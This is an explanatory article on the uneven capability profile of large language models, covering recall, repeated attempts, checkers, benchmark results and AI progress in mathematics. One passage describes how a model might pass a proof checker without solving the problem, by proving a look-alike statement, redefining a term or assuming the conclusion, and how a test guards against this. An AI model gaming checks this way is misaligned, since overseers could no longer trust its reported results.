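# The uneven abilities of large language models: recall and search against planning, overview and error correction

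## What is an uneven capability profile?

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to write text such as answers, essays, computer code and proofs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model's capability profile is how well it does at different kinds of task. The profile is uneven when the model does very well at some tasks and badly at others that seem no harder to a person.

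OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has such a profile. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently cut that figure to 240, and the model then helped bring it down to 186, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. An internal version had earlier solved ten open problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*.

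The same model often gets simple questions about pictures wrong. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 522 questions about photographs and short video clips to 25 models and twenty people. The questions need no expertise, only inferences an attentive adult makes at a glance. People got 93.1% right, while the best model, Astra, got 53.6%. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) prints some of the questions. One is whether two more books would fit in a long row of law journals, where the gaps plainly leave enough room. Another is about a photograph of a striped flag that the wind is blowing toward the camera. Astra got both wrong on all three attempts, as did the leading models from Anthropic and Google in the same test.

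This is good evidence that the profile is uneven, but it is mostly evidence about vision. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models and attributed 53% to misperceiving the picture, 41% to missing what the picture implied and only 5% to faulty logic. The gap is also partly due to the test's design, because they kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on its answer, which favours people.

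Failures on easy tasks can also shrink quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of a yearly survey of AI, contrasts the gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with models' results on a test of reading analog clocks. The best model on the clock test was right about half the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models still have this weakness, but it is milder. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 13.3% when the test appeared in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, achieved by GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra.

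### How developers train and run a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program shows the model a stretch of text with the next word missing, and the model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (about 175 billion in GPT-3, a model from 2020), which are the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the actual next word more likely. Developers repeat this process over web pages, books and transcripts. The model picks up grammar, facts and methods because these help it predict text.

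After pretraining, a model does little but continue text, so developers train it further. In one method, human workers compare several responses and choose the best, and developers use those choices to train the model. Another method, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, needs no human judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, and a program checks each result against the known answer or a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to use the approaches that passed.

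Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be far longer than the answer. On the picture questions, Astra averaged 2,896 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one) for every 40 tokens of answer.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and it has to hold the instructions, the documents and the model's own reasoning so far. When the window fills up on a long job, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier material with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. The company gave Astra notes that carry over from one window to the next, and a way to search the old windows.

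An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner. The software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and it can change results substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small puzzle games, scored on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the test's official harness and 38.3% after the company turned on compaction and let the model keep its earlier reasoning. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. So when a model seems to forget what it was doing, the cause may be that the harness discarded its earlier reasoning.

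### Six abilities in one task

Suppose a scientific society asks a model to organise a three-day conference on river ecology for 300 people, on a fixed budget.

The model can immediately name likely speakers in a dozen subfields, explain how visa letters work and draft a code of conduct. This is *recall*, which means producing facts, methods or examples learned in training without looking them up. The model can also draft forty timetables in a few minutes and keep the two in which no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. This is *parallel exploration*, which means making many separate attempts at one problem, at once or in quick succession, and keeping any that work. The extra attempts help only if something can identify the good ones. For timetables, a short program that counts clashes is enough. A *checker* is anything that tests whether an answer is right, such as this program, a proof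 assistant (software that verifies mathematical proofs) or a person.

No such program can decide what the conference should be for. It might bring ecologists together with the engineers who run dams, or stay a meeting of specialists. The society will learn which was better only afterwards, from who came and what they later did together. *Direction-setting* is judging, before the result is known, which question, approach or experiment is worth pursuing.

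*Planning* is finding an order of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A society organising a conference, for example, cannot print the programme before the speakers accept, and it should not sign with a caterer before checking that the venue allows one. An organiser can get every step right and still hold a conference that nobody wanted, so a test of planning reveals little about direction-setting.

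In the fourth month, a sponsor asks for a gala dinner on the last evening. A good organiser remembers that the budget is nearly spent and that a third of the speakers fly home that afternoon. This ability is *overview*, which means keeping track of the goal, the constraints and the work already done throughout a long task. OpenAI describes lapses in overview in its models before Astra, which sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

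Then registration stalls at sixty people. One organiser sends more reminders. Another finds out that a larger meeting falls in the same week, and moves the date. *Error correction* is noticing that a step or approach is wrong and repairing or abandoning it, and a model can be good at repairing mistakes without being good at noticing them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into something enjoyable. The first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game. Once Mollick complained, the model made each repair in minutes, but it had not spotted any of the problems itself. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or the vagueness of his request.

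### The history of the word "jagged"

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but could not match a one-year-old's perception and movement. A common explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve, so the older skills feel effortless to people but are hard to reproduce in machines. Astra's trouble with shelves and flags closely fits this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox.

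The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that reported a field experiment on how AI affects professionals' work. The paper describes the limit of what AI can do as an irregular line. Two tasks that look equally difficult may fall on opposite sides of it, and workers cannot easily tell which side a task is on. This differs from Moravec's point about movement and perception because it concerns neighbouring tasks within office work.

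On 25 July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" on X to describe how the best models could solve complex mathematics problems yet struggle with very simple questions. His example was a model that wrongly answered which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9. O'Toole (2026) reports in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within three minutes with a link to it, and that Karpathy conceded the word "jagged" might have come from there. By April 2025 Mollick was writing of "Jagged AGI", in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people in all areas. Mollick meant systems that were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, but still unreliable enough that users often needed an expert to find out where they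 fell short.

In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a more exact definition in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They define jaggedness as how far a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern, and propose an index to measure it. They compare models with people because people's abilities are uneven too. A model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people, or if it beats people by the same margin at every task. Differences between two models are a separate matter. For example, Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and trails it in software engineering.

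Someone who can do advanced mathematics can almost certainly do a child's word problem, so an examiner can test one of a person's skills and infer others. In a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that this inference breaks down with language models. One of the essay's examples is a sum about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple had added the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems with additions of this kind. The result dates from 2025, several generations of models ago, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would do on the same sums. Mitchell's argument does not depend on it, and the picture questions of October 2026 show the same problem in current models.

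By November 2026 Mollick was writing that the jaggedness of Claude Fable 5.2 no longer lay in simple errors and had become harder to describe. Tests at Epoch AI, a research group that gave models its own staff's tasks, suggest where some of it has gone. The tasks include graphic design and the planning of research projects, and they require a model to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Their successors did not reach the standard Epoch expects of an employee either, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

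### A more specific claim

Calling a model jagged means only that its strengths and weaknesses fall in unexpected places. A more specific description is that language models know more than any one person and can try far more approaches, but they choose poor directions, put steps in the wrong order, lose sight of the whole task and keep pursuing wrong approaches. This description combines at least six claims, each of which can be true of some models but not others.

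1. Models recall more than any one person. This could hold even for a model that often states falsehoods with confidence, because breadth and accuracy are different things.
2. Models gain a great deal from making many attempts. Whether they do depends on the checker as much as on the model.
3. Models are poor judges of which direction to take. A model might choose bad research questions and still do excellent work on a question that a person had chosen.
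4. Models put steps in the wrong order.
5. Models lose the goal or the constraints during long work. A model that orders ten steps perfectly may have forgotten the budget by the two-hundredth.
6. Models fail to notice their mistakes, or notice them and carry on regardless.

Two further claims concern the profile as a whole. The first is that the pattern is real and would persist under different tests and harnesses. The second is that something in how developers train models produces it. Neither follows from the other six claims. Even if all six were true, the profile might not be especially alien, since some academics also read very widely and start many projects but are poor at organising.

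## Do language models recall more than any person?

"Superhuman recall" can mean three things. A model may cover more fields than any one person, or be right more often about each fact. It may also produce a relevant fact that nobody has named, such as a formula from one branch of mathematics that settles a question in another. Breadth does not guarantee accuracy, and a model could state a theorem correctly when asked but fail to use it where it applies.

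### Breadth across fields

The best-known test of expert knowledge is Humanity's Last Exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it because models were scoring above 90% on popular older tests, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote questions for it, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Epoch AI counts 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. Some ask for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Syrian script. Others are about the microscopic anatomy of birds or the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

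The organisers put each proposed question to leading models and rejected it if a model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 candidates, according to The Brighter Side's *Humanity’s last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass*. Specialists then reviewed these in two rounds because, as *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) points out, a question can stump a model without testing advanced knowledge. Rejecting the questions that models could answer partly explains the very low early scores listed in Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*, such as 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for its o1.

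Scores are now far higher. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of HLE with 500 questions on knowledge and 500 on reasoning. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs it without tools, so models cannot look anything up (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 58% of the knowledge questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 50%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places overall.

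Models did worse on the half that tests knowledge, which is supposed to be their strength. This shows that the leading models still lack a good deal of specialist knowledge. It does not show that models reason better than they recall, because nobody has matched the two halves for difficulty.

The comparison with a single person has to rest on how the organisers put the exam together. Suppose the 500 knowledge questions were spread evenly over 100 subjects, five to a subject. Someone who knew five subjects perfectly would get 25 right, while Opus 5.5 got about 290. The real spread is less even, and many of the exam's questions are mathematical, but mathematicians also know only parts of mathematics. The models are therefore well ahead of any individual in breadth. Within one field, a specialist can easily know more than the model, because Opus 5.5 missed 42% of the knowledge questions, and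 a specialist had supplied the answer to each of them.

These scores are approximate. The original filter kept questions that earlier models had failed, which makes models look less knowledgeable than they are. But the HLE-Diamond questions are public, so some of the answers may be in training data. Some of the official answers in the original exam are also wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer. The reviewers excluded questions of pure factual recall, so the error rate among knowledge questions could be different. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes it as a replacement for use once errors in the original prevent scores from rising further.

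GPQA Diamond, an older test of graduate-level science questions, no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September 2026.

### Accuracy and the "hallucination rate"

An exam that counts only right answers rewards guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, also records what a model does when it lacks the answer. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The current version has 3,000 questions, which the firm keeps private.

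One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A second model grades the replies and would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as an abstention. The models being tested have no tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

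The hallucination rate is then

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partially correct answers + abstentions).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

A model can have both a high hallucination rate and a high score, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and abstains on 2. Its hallucination rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 12 wrong and abstains on 48, for a rate of 12 out of 60, or 20%. The first model has the higher rate, but it gave fewer wrong answers and more than twice as many correct ones.

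In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. How often each model gave a false answer also depends on its accuracy. The firm reports accuracy of 58% for Carbon, ten points above Argon. On the firm's index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, Opus 5.5 scored 48, which implies that it got about 65% right. GPT-6.2 Astra must have done at least as well, since only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than Astra.

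| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% or more | 59% | 21% or less | 24% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

When Opus 5.5 answers a question of this difficulty, it is wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in fourteen for Carbon. Only an expert should be able to answer these questions, and errors on everyday questions are presumably much rarer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Carbon leads Opus 5.5 on the firm's index, 54 to 48, because the index subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. Someone who can easily check answers might still prefer Opus 5.5, which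 answers more questions correctly.

The formula counts a wrong answer as a "hallucination" even if the model learned it from a source that was wrong, such as a web page with a false date, rather than making it up. It also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Opus 5.5 attempted more of the questions than Carbon did, so such guesses may account for part of its lead in accuracy.

Models have become much more accurate in a year. In the first round, in November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave a wrong answer to about half of all the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for at most a fifth of the questions on the revised set. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question in the first round would have come fourth out of 36 on the index. But the hallucination rate has sometimes risen, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to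 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon.

Most people would have a low hallucination rate on this test because they would say they had no idea when asked for something like the heating value of coke. The leading models know far more of the answers than these people do, but all except the two Gemini models are probably worse at recognising which ones they don't know.

### Finding the fact that nobody named

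Both tests state exactly what they want to know. In research, the difficulty is often that nobody has realised which fact is relevant.

Mathematicians first found language models helpful for searching the literature. Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that ChatGPT was "fantastic" at finding the right references, including connections that Google Scholar misses because it does not search by meaning. But ChatGPT can also search the web, so it may have looked up some of these references rather than recalled them.

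Clearer evidence comes from a problem posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than 1,000 open puzzles. The problem, now numbered 1196, dates from 1966 and concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve it (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*). Mathematicians who had worked on the problem began by rephrasing it in the language of probability, but ChatGPT left it in its original terms and applied a formula well known in related parts of mathematics.

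Terence Tao of UCLA said that the people who had looked at the problem collectively made a slight wrong turn at the first move. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared the solution to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of human taste and convention. ChatGPT's proof was badly written, and it took experts to work out what it meant. Price's collaborator Kevin Barreto then had software translate it into Lean, a proof assistant, which certified that it was correct.

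Mathematicians already knew the formula, and the model's advantage was that it started from a different place than everyone else had. It is hard to judge from successes alone how reliably models do this. Castelvecchi notes that some of the earlier solutions that Price and Barreto obtained to other Erdős problems reused techniques from the literature. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were having scattered successes among many failures that nobody reports. The Erdős problem shows that a model can retrieve an unexpected formula, but without a count of the failures, we can't tell how often it will.

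People sometimes make such connections too. The blog post *it's in the literature* describes how Thomas Royen, a retired pharmaceutical statistician, proved the Gaussian correlation inequality, a famous conjecture. While brushing his teeth, he saw that he could combine two standard formulas from his field to prove a more general theorem. The people working on the conjecture expected the proof to need very difficult geometry and did not know the statisticians' formulas.

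The post presents Royen's proof as a model for how language models produce theirs. A program trained on most of the mathematical literature is well placed to find gaps of this kind and fill them in bulk. This is a good account of why breadth should matter. Royen succeeded because the two halves of the proof were known to groups who did not read each other's work, and a model has been trained on both. The account fits the Erdős problem less well, since a shared habit held people back there. The post's author also doubts that the trick produced the greatest breakthroughs in mathematics, or that it will carry over well to other sciences, the humanities or management.

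### The ciphers of autumn 2026

Breaking a historical cipher seems to require recalling a great deal, such as old languages, old code systems and the names of forgotten regiments. In the autumn of 2026, people used general-purpose models to solve dozens of these ciphers. The best known is an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, with two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters that gave the positions of French and allied troops. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode it in six hours, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times. Church had only a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. The model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs that different specialists normally do, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*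 (2026).

Solving a simple cipher combines recall and search. Suppose each symbol in a French message stands for one letter. The solver assumes that the most frequent symbol is "e", the most common letter in French, and looks at what that implies for the words around it. If the text turns to gibberish, the solver backs up and tries something else. Recall supplies the likely guesses, including phrases that an officer of the period would have used, and search tries them out. The solver checks the result by seeing whether it is readable French.

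Church's own account supports the search explanation. He told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". He said traditional methods work on ciphers like this one but take so long that historians leave such ciphers alone. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew a similar conclusion from another case, in which Claude Fable 5.1 produced a solution to a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The case fitted his view that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing. It is a weaker example, because a reader's comment on Schneier's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) links to a document that disputes the solution.

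Recall mattered as well. It seems to have let a non-specialist take on the letter, although most of the six hours probably went on search. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period, so that knowledge must have come from the model. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Tomokiyo expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data for a model to use. That could mean too little background knowledge to suggest good guesses, or too little text to test them on.

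### Litt's puzzle

In the spring of 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was puzzled that models were not already making big discoveries. He told Castelvecchi that they had superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics, had shown that they could reason well, and did not get tired or demotivated. Litt was fairly unimpressed by what AI had achieved in mathematics up to then, and called the solution to the Erdős problem "reasonably interesting", but he thought the sceptics were wrong about AI's potential.

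One possible answer is that human mathematicians have some further ability that models lack. Litt left this open, since nobody knows what makes a person good at mathematics. Another possible answer, suggested by a remark in the same article, is that models cannot yet write long enough proofs. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expected the company's internal models to produce proofs of about ten pages soon. The models then available could manage three or four pages at most. Proofs of a hundred pages were out of reach. With such a limit, a model would fail on a problem whose shortest proof ran to fifty pages, even if it knew every published theorem.

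The big discoveries came within months. By late November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could cite formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization in Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. So what models lacked in the spring was not something that only people can have. It probably wasn't knowledge either, since Litt already considered theirs superhuman.

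A narrower version of the puzzle remains. According to a reader's comment under *it's in the literature*, Litt wrote in a blog post that February that he had seen little sign of models building new theory on their own, as opposed to proving results within existing frameworks. People had posed both the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis long before, so progress on them does not show that models can decide for themselves what mathematics should be about.

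## What do models gain by trying many approaches?

One advantage Litt listed is that models do not get tired or demotivated. A person who has failed at a problem ten times usually moves on, but a model can make a three-hundredth attempt as readily as the first. How much this helps depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed and whether there is a way to recognise a success.

### The odds of at least one success

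Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and that its attempts are independent, so the result of one says nothing about the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At least one therefore succeeds about 95% of the time.

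| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Repeated attempts help most with problems that the model can solve occasionally. They help little with problems far beyond the model, as the last row shows, and easy problems leave little room for improvement.

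### Why the checker matters

Pass@k counts a success whenever at least one attempt is right, even if nobody knows which one. In the example above, about 3 of the 300 attempts are right. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, or about 15. Only 3 of the roughly 18 answers it accepts, or about 17%, are then right.

If f is the share of wrong answers that slip through, the share of accepted answers that are right is

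p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p)).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so running the model ten times as long would produce ten times as many accepted answers, but five out of six would still be wrong. A better checker or a better model would raise the share that are right. With a checker that accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the share is 91%. With the original checker, which accepts 5% of wrong answers, and a model that is right 30% of the time, it is 90%. So a checker that is good enough for routine work can be useless on problems the model rarely solves.

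Mathematics has unusually good checkers, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. But a model might still pass the check without proving the conjecture, by proving a statement that merely resembles it, redefining a term so that it becomes trivial, or adding the conclusion as an assumption. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of open problems that guards against all of these. A separate program compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy, rejects any extra assumptions and rechecks the whole proof in Lean from scratch.

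A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Erdős problem 741, for example, concerns the "density" of certain sets of numbers, and "density" has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third.

Checkers can also reject good answers. Epoch AI runs another collection of unsolved problems, where each answer is an object such as a graph or a polynomial. Each problem has its own program to test whether the object works. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), models get four runs at each problem, and a mathematician then confirms anything the program accepts. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom report that Epoch AI withdrew two of the problems in July 2026 because the programs for them could not recognise correct solutions reliably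 enough.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula for pass@k assumes independent attempts, but attempts by one model are rarely independent. They draw on the same training, so an idea missing from one is often missing from all.

If a model solves one of 100 problems every time and never solves the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, as in the earlier example. But after 300 attempts at each problem, it has still solved only one. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore exaggerates the benefit of repeated attempts. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately, and for many problems p may be practically zero.

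Different systems can also fail on the same problems. First Proof tests AI on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. In its second round, the organisers ran four systems on ten problems. The systems did not all use the same model, as one relied mainly on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two on ChatGPT. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one system received a passing grade on seven of the problems, so all four failed on the other three. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the team from ETH Zurich, told Nature that in some of these cases the systems seemed to lack "one more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution used. Three problems are too few to show much, and they may have been the hardest.

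Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can make a model's attempts more alike. Suppose a standard method solves most problems of some type, but one problem requires an unusual method, which the model tries 2% of the time. In 100 attempts, the model has an 87% chance of solving that problem at least once. Training then rewards the standard method because it usually works, and the unusual one drops to 0.1% of attempts. The model's average score rises, but its chance of solving that problem in 100 attempts falls below 10%.

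In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The models with this training did better when each had one attempt, but the versions without it solved a wider range of problems when each had many attempts, often hundreds. This shows that training can narrow the range of a model's attempts. The models tested were much weaker than the ones that produced the mathematics of 2026, so the result doesn't show how far training has narrowed Astra's attempts.

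### The 2026 record in mathematics

The successes with Erdős problems left open how many attempts had failed. Terence Tao raised this question again in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom called announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Several efforts have since supplied the denominator by reporting how many attempts were made.

The early results were modest. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems that, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

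A more systematic scan covered 700 conjectures that Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open. An AI system screened them, and human experts evaluated what it found. The scan found answers to 13, or just under 2%. Five of these, or 0.7% of the 700, seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the figure mixes proofs with literature searches and because some of the "open" problems were not open.

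Another team ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had translated into Lean by then. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems. It settled four of those problems beyond dispute.

Bloom had complained that such problems make a poor test, because many are obscure and can be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

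OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published the model's 722 papers on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The model had solved 63% of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42%. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others.

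| Effort | Problems | Resolved | Share | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of conjectures listed as open | 700 | 13, of which 5 seemingly new | 1.9% | AI screening, then experts |
| Scan of statements written in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | 68 | 2 | 3% | Lean |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9%, or 6% in full | Lean for 42% |

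The problems in these rows differ too much in difficulty for the percentages to be ranked. Solving 9% of a set that includes some of the best-known questions in mathematics is a far greater achievement than solving 2% of a list with many forgotten ones. But in every row the model failed on at least nine problems out of ten. The release was valuable because Lean and human readers could pick out the successes.

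For the October release, OpenAI's models tried many problems more than they tried many approaches to each one. OpenAI told reporters that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem concentrated the search on a single problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the computing cost millions of dollars.

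A single agent can still try and abandon many approaches within one run. Outsiders can't count them, because OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The best of the October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros that matter lie on the line at the centre of a strip. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side, using much more computing than it did for the average result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

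Of the 300 highest-ranked open problems in that analysis, 95 were resolved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 and people alone resolved seven, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

### Gowers on the "nose" for progress

In August, before most of this had happened, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026). OpenAI had just announced solutions to ten major problems. One solution gave the first example of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. Another showed that a quantity called the multicolour Ramsey number grows faster than exponentially. Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive, but argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they should have produced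 many more, given their speed.

Gowers noticed that nearly all of the models' most famous results were counterexamples, including those that disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures. One could infer that models are especially good at finding counterexamples.

Gowers doubted this, partly because it is hard to say what a counterexample is. Vinogradov's theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. In logical symbols, it begins "there is a number N such that", which makes it look like a claim that something exists. Gluskin's result on how different two geometric spaces can be has almost the same logical form. Yet every mathematician would call Vinogradov's result a theorem and Gluskin's an example, because Gluskin had to find the two spaces, whereas N follows from the proof without a search.

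People call an object a counterexample when it refutes something they had good reason to believe, but few experts had strongly believed that non-sofic groups were impossible. Proving a general theorem also involves searching for something that exists, such as a useful intermediate claim or a strong enough technique, so a talent for existence questions would show up nearly everywhere in mathematics.

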